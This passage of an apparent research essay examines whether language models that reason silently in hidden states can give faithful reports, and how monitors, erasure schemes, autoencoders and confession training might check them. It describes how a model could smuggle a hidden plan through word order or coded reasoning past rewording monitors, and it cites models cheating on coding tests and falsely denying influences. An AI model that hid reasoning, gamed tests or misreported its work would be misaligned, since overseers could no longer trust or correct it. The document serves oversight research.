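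A model's success at predicting its own answers is weaker evidence that it can report its reasoning accurately. The model can silently work out its answer to a question and predict that. It would do well because it is the system being predicted, even if it observed nothing about how it works. Claude could correctly predict that it would answer 95 to 36 + 59 and still wrongly say that it carries the one.

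Training can also improve reports directly. Lederman and Mahowald list several projects that trained models to report on their internal states, including one by Belinda Li and colleagues in November 2025 that trained language models to explain their own computations. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Rivera (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to detect concepts injected at a single token. Its accuracy rose from 0.4% to 85% on concepts not used in training. Even a small model can therefore learn to detect at least one kind of internal change, so the low scores in Lindsey's experiment don't reflect a fixed limit of transformers.

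But Rivera could mark each report right or wrong because he knew which concept he had injected. For ordinary silent reasoning, nobody knows the correct answers. If trainers reward explanations that look right to them, they would probably reward Claude's account of carrying the one. The question of whether a report could be made necessary includes whether trainers can reward honest reports without knowing the correct answers.

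### Tests on models built to reason silently

Most of this evidence comes from ordinary transformers, which have only one pass through their layers to report on. A model built to reason silently has more computation to report on, but may retain less of it. Two studies from 2026 tried concept injection on looped models.

Wang and Reid counted an injected concept as reported if it became the model's most likely answer. Ouro reported 31% of concepts. None of the 97 concepts they tried ranked even among Huginn's 100 most likely words, at any injection strength. An ordinary transformer with 27 billion parameters, about ten times Ouro's size, also failed.

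Huginn did far better when the researchers replaced a concept it was already about to mention, listing the new concept among its top five words in 124 of 126 trials. This shows that its hidden states control what it says, but not that it can report on them. As Lindsey points out, a model pushed towards the word "love" may say it without recognising a thought about love.

Wang and Reid suggest that Ouro's advantage comes from its training, which requires the state at the end of every loop to predict the next word, whereas Huginn's training scores only the final output. If they are right, developers could make silent reasoning easier to report by training the intermediate states to connect with words. But the study compared one model of each kind, and the two also differ in size, training data and structure, so the explanation remains a guess.

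Ouro's 31% also needs qualifying because it depends on which loop receives the injection. In *Loop as a Bridge*, Chen, Liu and Shao (2026) injected 50 concepts into Ouro models one loop at a time. The models became better at identifying a concept only when it was injected in the final loop. Chen, Liu and Shao had expected extra loops to give the model more opportunity to examine its own states, but found no sign of this for the earlier loops.

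Ouro's report may leave out the early loops because later loops had overwritten them. When Wang and Reid changed a concept in the second loop alone, later loops often undid the change. In the failed trials, the answer they were trying to produce typically ranked 7th at the end of the second loop but 44th by the end of the fourth, when the original answer was back in first place. Even if this explains the omission, someone reading the report still can't learn from it what happened in the early loops.

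A model's hidden states can also contain information that the model doesn't report. Chen and colleagues asked Ouro to judge whether answers were correct or safe, and separately trained probes to make the same judgements from its hidden states. The probes generally did better than Ouro itself. Running more loops narrowed the gap, but partly because the probes got worse.

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) found something similar much earlier in the reasoning. A probe read the hidden states of an Ouro model during its first 48 tokens of work on a logic puzzle, before the model had stated an answer. Given one attempt that would succeed and one that would fail, the probe ranked them correctly 75.8% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the model's stated confidence. Some of the probe's accuracy came from recognising hard questions, but it also picked the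 better of two attempts at the same question 74% of the time. Kirin stresses that the study does not show that the model uses this information or could report it. The information was also at least partly visible in the text, since another language model that read the same 48 tokens did about as well.

No published experiment appears to have asked a Coconut-type model how it reached an answer and compared its reply with the actual computation. Many of these models are too small for such a test to be useful. For example, a version of GPT-2 trained only on arithmetic can hardly describe its methods. The looped models can answer questions, but their reports have been tested only on single planted concepts. A report on long silent reasoning would have to cover many intermediate results and how they depended on one another, and nobody has shown that any model can produce one.

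What the injection experiments do support is treating a model's claims and denials differently. Suppose that experimenters inject a concept on half of all trials, and that Opus 4.1 names it 20% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it names a concept, there almost certainly was an injection. If it otherwise says that it noticed nothing, the chance that there was an injection anyway is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.44.$$

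The chance was 0.5 before the experimenter asked, so the experimenter learns very little from the denial. A doctor who asks a model whether the patient's sex affected its diagnosis will probably get a denial too. The model may find an influence that arose naturally even harder to notice than a planted one, and a correct diagnosis would not make the denial more credible.

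## Whether a report could be made necessary

When a model wrongly denies that a patient's sex affected its diagnosis, the denial can't make the diagnosis worse, because the diagnosis is already fixed. If altering a report wouldn't change the answer, the computation doesn't need the report. A designer could try to make a false report harm the answer, but the model would then have to write the report before fixing its answer, which would make the report a piece of written reasoning.

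A single report on a single answer can't be made necessary, but designers have other options. If work continues after the report, as when the bank asks for advice following a refusal, the report can describe one stretch of silent reasoning and serve as input to the next. Designers can also require the report to be good enough for some other purpose, such as rebuilding the hidden state it describes. Or they can stop trying to make the report necessary and try to reward honesty instead.

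### Erasing everything except the text

Suppose a model reasons silently for a while and writes a report. The software then deletes all the model's hidden states and starts a new run in which the model sees only the report. Later steps can use the model's earlier work only if the report contains it, so a wrong report can spoil the rest of the work, as a wrong carry does in written multiplication.

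The idea has a precedent in ordinary written reasoning. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, had a model read a question and write out its reasoning, then took the question away and made the same model answer from the reasoning alone. ("Markovian" describes a process whose next step depends only on its present state.) If $x$ is the question, $z$ the reasoning and $y$ the answer, an ordinary model draws its answer from $\pi(y \mid x, z)$ and a Markovian one from $\pi(y \mid z)$. The reward during training was

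$$R = \log \pi(y \mid z) - \log \pi_0(y \mid z_0),$$

where $y$ is the correct answer and $\pi_0$ and $z_0$ are the untrained model and its reasoning. The model earned more the easier its text made it to find the right answer.

The training changed what the model wrote. When asked to add fifteen numbers, Llama 3.1 8B at first listed them and stated a wrong total. After training, it added them one at a time. Over five sets of problems, the Markovian model averaged 66.6%, compared with 70.2% for a model that had similar training but could still see the question. The Markovian model did slightly better on school science but scored 13 points lower on MMLU's exam questions, perhaps because its 150 tokens of reasoning had to include everything relevant from the question.

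Viteri and colleagues also checked whether other models could use the text. As training went on, Llama's reasoning on school mathematics became more helpful to Mistral, Phi and even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. This is a useful test of premise 4 because it can catch a private code that rewording misses. If Llama had been writing "red" for green, a model that didn't share the code would have taken "red" to mean red and made mistakes.

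Erasing the question doesn't by itself prevent rationalisation. A model could settle the answer while reading the question, write a justification that contains it, and then copy the answer from that text once the question is gone. The model would need the text to answer, but the reasoning in it could be invented. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the text is sufficient for the answer. A stronger claim would require a task too long for the model to finish while reading, as in premise 2.

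*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) made erasure practical for long reasoning by having a model reason in chunks of about 8,000 tokens. After each chunk, the software clears the store and restarts the model with the original question and roughly the last 4,000 tokens of its reasoning. This was done to save money, because attention takes more computation as the text grows. By the paper's estimate, training a small model to reason for an average of about 94,000 tokens would take 7 months on one H100 chip this way, compared with 27 months using the usual method. At 24,000 tokens, the small model did at least as well as one trained without interruptions. Some much larger models could already work across the breaks without special training.

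So erasure can be practical when a model already reasons in text. But this design was not meant to constrain what the text says, and it does so only loosely. The model can still see the question, so if it can solve the problem silently, it can ignore the carried-over text and start again. The text can also hold more information than a hidden state. At 15 bits a token, 4,000 tokens can hold 60,000 bits, while a hidden state of 2,560 16-bit numbers can hold 40,960.

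### Channels that stay open

The report is necessary only if nothing else can carry the same information, and a transformer by default has other ways to carry it. *Reasoning as Compression* (2026) notes that the part of the model that predicts the answer attends to the prompt as well as to the reasoning.

Blocking that route is not enough. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, stop the answer from attending to the question but leave the stored hidden states of the reasoning tokens in place. With this block alone, replacing Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning with dots changed 61% of its answers on an easy science test, up from 4%, and accuracy did not suffer. That looks like a large gain in reliance on the text. But the model formed those stored states while it could still see the question, and they can contain information about it that never appears in words. Writing $h_z$ for these states, the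 design guarantees

$$\pi(y \mid x, h_z) = \pi(y \mid h_z),$$

whereas a reader needs the same equation with the text $z$ in place of $h_z$. CASE also did better than a version that deleted the question and made the model reread the bare text. One likely reason is that the old states held something useful that the text did not.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, intervene only during training. In one of their methods, the model runs as usual, but the training signal can't strengthen the answer's direct attention to the prompt. Their methods made shortcuts more visible in the written reasoning, including on a coding task where models could cheat by memorising the test cases. The trained model can still take such a shortcut, so the methods change what the model tends to do but don't guarantee it.

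An agent has still more routes, such as leaving notes in a file or sending a message to another model. Some experimental systems adjust their own weights while they work, and Redwood Research counts this as hidden reasoning because an update can carry information from the last layers back to the first. A developer who wanted the report to be the only route would have to close or read all of these.

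### A report every hundred swaps

The five-cup game shows what erasure can achieve under controlled conditions. Suppose a model built like Coconut silently follows the game's 1,000 swaps and reports the arrangement after every hundredth one. After each report, the software deletes the model's hidden states. It must also hide the starting arrangement and all the swaps so far, or the model could work out the arrangement again from the beginning. The model then continues with only its own report and the next 100 swaps.

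Each report has to identify one of 120 arrangements, which takes

$$\log_2 120 \approx 6.9 \text{ bits}.$$

The model writes nine reports before the final answer, so about 62 bits in all pass through text. If the fourth report has red and green exchanged, the final answer will too, unless a later slip cancels the error. The model writes that report after it has silently tracked swaps 301 to 400, but it needs the report to track the 600 that follow. So in this case, a report on silent reasoning does have the necessity guarantee.

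The guarantee covers only the reports. The model writes nothing about the 99 arrangements between one report and the next, and it may never have formed any of them.

More frequent reports would leave less uncovered:

| Report after every | Reports before the answer | Bits the reports must carry | Arrangements left unreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 swaps | 9 | 62 | 990 |
| 5 swaps | 199 | 1,374 | 800 |
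| 1 swap | 999 | 6,900 | 0 |

Reports also slow the model down. Suppose the model takes one silent step per swap and 20 tokens per report. Reporting every 100 swaps adds 180 tokens to 1,000 silent steps, or 18%. Reporting every five swaps adds 3,980 tokens and makes the game take about five times as long. At one report per swap, the model might as well reason in writing. Each report also interrupts the training signal that shapes Coconut's hidden states. A developer who chose silent reasoning for its speed and ease of training would lose some of both with every report.

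In return, the developer gets a limit on how long reasoning can stay hidden. With a report and a full erasure every 100 steps, the longest hidden chain is about 100 forward passes deep instead of 1,000, provided the reports count as readable text. A secret plan that the model works out during one stretch can't survive into the next unless the model writes it down or can derive it again, but an aim that comes from the weights does survive.

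The model could still hide a plan inside its reports, because twenty tokens can hold about 300 bits, far more than the 6.9 needed to specify the arrangement. The model can mention the five balls in 120 different orders, so a report could describe a false arrangement in words and convey the true one through the order, and the model would still get the later stretches right. Always listing the cups from 1 to 5 would close this particular gap. For reports on less orderly subjects, a second model could reword each one before the first model continues. Redwood Research suggests that the rewording could even replace long numbers that have no clear source.

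Redwood Research also warns that infrequent rewording protects much less. A model could reason at length in a code, or silently in the case considered here, and then state the result in plain language. The rewording would destroy the coded steps but preserve their result. But frequent rewording would make the model much slower to run, because it would have to recompute its stored states after every change to the text.

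The cup game is also unusually easy to divide into parts. The software can show the swaps in batches, and the model only needs to carry the cups' current arrangement from one batch to the next. A model that is looking for a proof or planning a company's backups usually needs to see the whole problem, and nobody can say in advance which facts its report must contain. Hiding too much of the problem would make the model fail, while hiding too little would let it reach an answer without relying on its report.

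### Text good enough to rebuild the hidden state

Some researchers ask of a report only that it contain the information in the hidden state. This lets them train reports without knowing what a true one would say. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do it with two additional models. A verbaliser receives a hidden state $h$ from the model under study and describes it in words. A reconstructor receives only the words and tries to produce the original state:

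$$h \;\longrightarrow\; \text{text} \;\longrightarrow\; \hat{h}.$$

Training rewards both models for making $\hat{h}$ close to $h$. All three models start as copies of the same network, and the one under study doesn't change.

A description of this kind has an advantage over an ordinary self-report. When Claude explained how it added 36 and 59, it could have written the same explanation whatever its hidden states contained. A verbaliser that wrote the same description for every state would score poorly, because the reconstructor couldn't use it to tell one state from another.

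Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives some evidence that the descriptions are useful. In one test, Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An automated auditor identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with access to the descriptions, compared with under 3% without them. Anthropic could check these answers because it had planted the motive. The descriptions also indicated that Claude suspected a test on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of conversations with real users. Nobody can check the 26% directly, but the low figure for real users at least suggests that the verbaliser doesn't produce descriptions of suspicion regardless of the input.

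The model under study never reads any of this text, so its answers don't depend on it. Jia and colleagues distinguish between sufficient and necessary text in written reasoning generally. Text is sufficient if a reader could predict the answer from it, which they write as low uncertainty $H(A \mid C)$ about the answer $A$ given the text $C$. It is necessary only if changing the text changes the answer. Natural language autoencoders are designed to produce text that is sufficient for the reconstructor, which is a different system from the one that did the reasoning.

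Sufficiency is also weak evidence of which parts of a hidden state mattered. A model that has just read a medical record will have the patient's sex in its hidden states whether or not it affects the diagnosis, and a perfect description would mention it either way. To find out whether it does affect the diagnosis, researchers would still have to change it and see if the diagnosis changes.

A description can contain false statements and still allow a good reconstruction. Anthropic found descriptions with made-up details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the conversation. Researchers can catch these errors by checking the conversation, but they have no similar record for checking claims about the model's thinking. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. Describing every step of a long text is also impractical,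 because each description covers a single hidden state and takes hundreds of tokens.

The score can't ensure that the words keep their usual meanings either. If the verbaliser swapped "red" and "green" and the reconstructor swapped them back, the rebuilt states would be the same as before.

A reader may also credit the descriptions with more insight than they have. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether earlier methods of putting hidden states into words provide information about the model or only about what it has read. In the conference version, *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, they report that such methods can succeed on popular benchmarks without access to the model's internals. Nisbett and Wilson's standard applies here too, and the benchmarks do not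 distinguish inside knowledge from an outsider's guess. The auditing test seems less open to this objection, because the auditor did much better with the descriptions than with other tools.

A developer could go further and make the model depend on the text. After each step, the software would turn the hidden state into words, rebuild the state from those words and let the model continue from the rebuilt version. All the information would then pass through English text, a loophole that Redwood Research closed by refusing to count such text as readable. If the descriptions are long enough for near-perfect reconstruction, the system behaves just like one that passes its hidden states along directly, so the developer could remove the translation to save time.

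The objection is that even if the words start with their ordinary meanings, training pushes them to encode a vector as exactly as possible, which may well erode those meanings. This design guarantees that the report is necessary, but it works against premise 4.

### What monitors recovered from silent reasoning

Several groups have tried to read latent reasoning directly, and they disagree about what they found. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, call the hidden thoughts of Coconut-style models compressed but faithful encodings of reasoning steps. A simple linear map could translate them into something close to the states of a model that reasons in words. Yet removing all the hidden thoughts changed only 10.7% of answers. When the researchers copied reasoning from one problem into another, copied text changed 95% of answers and copied hidden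 thoughts changed 2.5%. The models therefore relied far more on what they had written than on hidden thoughts that researchers could decode.

Decoding CODI's thoughts into their most likely words often yields the intermediate results of a sum. But Aswal and colleagues got such results even more often from a comparison model that had fixed placeholder tokens in place of thoughts, and so passed no hidden state from one step to the next. The decoded numbers, even if real, are therefore not evidence that CODI reasons by passing hidden states between steps, as its design suggests.

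A monitor needs to detect the monitored property, though, and it may not need an accurate history of the computation to do that. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, August 2026) compared how well monitors could detect such properties in written and silent reasoning, using small models built on Llama 3.2 1B. One model reasoned in writing. The other two, CODI and SIM-CoT, reasoned silently, but SIM-CoT adds a decoder that learns to turn each hidden thought into a written step.

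Some prompts contained a hint that gave the correct answer, such as "I think the answer is 1020". A model counted as relying on the hint if it gave that answer with the hint and a different one without it. The monitor saw only the version with the hint and had to judge whether the model had relied on it. Ferreira and colleagues first trained the models to use hints, because some didn't otherwise, and trained most of the monitors on labelled examples.

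The table gives approximate average scores. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | What the monitor had | School mathematics | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | reasoning and answer | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| CODI | answer only | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| CODI | answer and decoded thoughts | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| SIM-CoT | answer only | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| SIM-CoT | answer and decoded thoughts | 0.89 | 0.77 |
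| SIM-CoT | answer and text from its own decoder | 0.83 | 0.80 |

In mathematics, thoughts decoded with the logit lens closed most of the gap between silent and written reasoning. The logit lens is a standard way to see which words a hidden state makes most likely, and its output was noisy but often contained the right numbers. SIM-CoT's purpose-built decoder helped less. On the common-sense questions, neither method helped. The purpose-built decoder kept producing a stock phrase about "People", and the logit lens mostly produced unreadable fragments.

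These results challenge the simple contrast between trustworthy written reasoning and opaque silent reasoning. In mathematics, monitors that could read the hidden states did only slightly worse without the text. On the common-sense questions, the written reasoning didn't help the monitors. The common-sense result fits the necessity argument fairly well, because the models didn't need to write to answer those questions. Without any hints, a model that simply answered got 68% right, and one that reasoned in writing got 63%. In mathematics the figures were 26% and 62%.

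In mathematics, however, the monitor succeeded because the model ignored its own working. When the model relied on a hint, its answer contradicted the last step of its written calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. The monitor could detect this mismatch because the text recorded an honest attempt at the problem. On the common-sense questions, the model could easily write a plausible argument for the hinted answer, and clear mismatches were much rarer. When Ferreira and colleagues created mismatches by swapping in reasoning from other questions, the monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

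Monitors that read the hidden states at the answer did best in most cases, scoring around 0.9 in mathematics for both written and silent reasoning. But on a different set of common-sense questions, the score for SIM-CoT fell to 0.53, which is hardly better than guessing.

Extending these results to leading models would be risky. The study used one small base model, one kind of hint, and mathematics problems that take only a few steps. Its monitors also learned from labeled examples, and a developer worried about a secret plan has few of those. Outsiders extracted the decoded text from hidden states that the model used. The model didn't report any of it, so the study doesn't make the model's own account of its reasoning more credible. But it suggests that if silent reasoning becomes common, developers may learn more from the hidden states than from asking the model.

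### Paying for honesty

A developer can also reward the model for an honest report without making the report necessary. In December 2025, OpenAI described a method of this kind, which it calls confessions. After answering, the model writes a separate account of whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. Another model grades the confession for honesty alone, and the grade has no effect on the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a coding task can therefore keep any reward it got for the answer and get another for admitting that it cheated.

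Separating the rewards removes one strong reason to lie, and in OpenAI's tests the trained model usually admitted its violations. But the judge can only check what the transcript shows. It can tell that the model ignored a word limit or wrote expected test results into its code, but not why the model did so, or whether a diagnosis depended on the patient's sex. If the judge accepts a false confession, training rewards it. OpenAI hopes that admitting the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent lie. That seems plausible for misconduct visible in the transcript, but much less so for events in the hidden states, where the judge has no evidence against even a simple lie.

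A rough calculation shows how much depends on checking. Suppose a false claim gains a model $g$ if nobody catches it, a caught one costs the model $F$, and the developer catches a fraction $p$ of them. Lying doesn't pay if

$$pF > (1-p)\,g.$$

A developer can make up for rare checks with a larger penalty. If it catches 5% of false claims, the penalty has to be more than 19 times the gain. But if nobody can check a claim, $p$ is zero and no penalty is large enough.

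Researchers can check some claims about silent reasoning without looking inside the model, because those claims imply something about its behaviour. If a model reports that the patient's sex made a diagnosis more likely, researchers can test this by removing that fact and rerunning the case many times. Jia and colleagues describe related work in which training rewards written reasoning for helping a second model predict what the first would do if the input changed. The same reward could apply to after-the-fact reports. It would train a model to describe influences that researchers can detect by varying the input, including the one that Qwen3-8B left out of its reasoning about thyroid patients.

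Checking a single claim this way may take hundreds of runs, and the results can't determine what decided any one diagnosis. Such checks can also rarely detect differences of method. Claude would answer 95 to 36 + 59 whether it carried the one or combined an estimate with a last digit. Even its mistakes might not reveal the method, because forgetting the carry and estimating ten too low both lead to 85.

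Planted thoughts, like those Rivera used in training, allow a more direct check because researchers know what they planted. Researchers might hope that a model trained this way also reports its own thoughts truthfully, but it might instead learn to notice the unusual disturbance that an injection causes. They can't easily find out which, because they don't know the right answer for natural thoughts.

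The table sets out what each design guarantees and the assumption it relies on.

| Design | What it guarantees | On what assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing hidden states and continuing from the report | Later steps can use earlier results only through the report | No other channel is open, the model can't redo the work, and the words keep their ordinary meaning |
| A report every 100 swaps, with erasure | Right answers are strong evidence that the reports were right; the 99 arrangements in between are unconstrained | The same, with earlier swaps hidden and no code in the wording |
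| Blocking the answer's view of the question only | The answer doesn't read the question directly | The model keeps no question information in its stored states, if the text is to be the only route |
| Natural language autoencoder | The text carries enough information to rebuild the hidden state approximately | The verbaliser and reconstructor use words as people do |
| The same text, fed back into the model | All information passes through the text | The words keep their ordinary meaning although training pushes them to encode a vector |
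| Monitors that read decoded thoughts | Nothing beyond their measured accuracy | New cases resemble those in the tests |
| Confessions | An incentive to admit what the judge can detect | The judge is hard to fool, and honesty extends to what it can't see |
| Rewards for claims that experiments can check | An incentive to describe influences that experiments can measure | Checks are frequent enough, and honesty extends to claims nobody checks |
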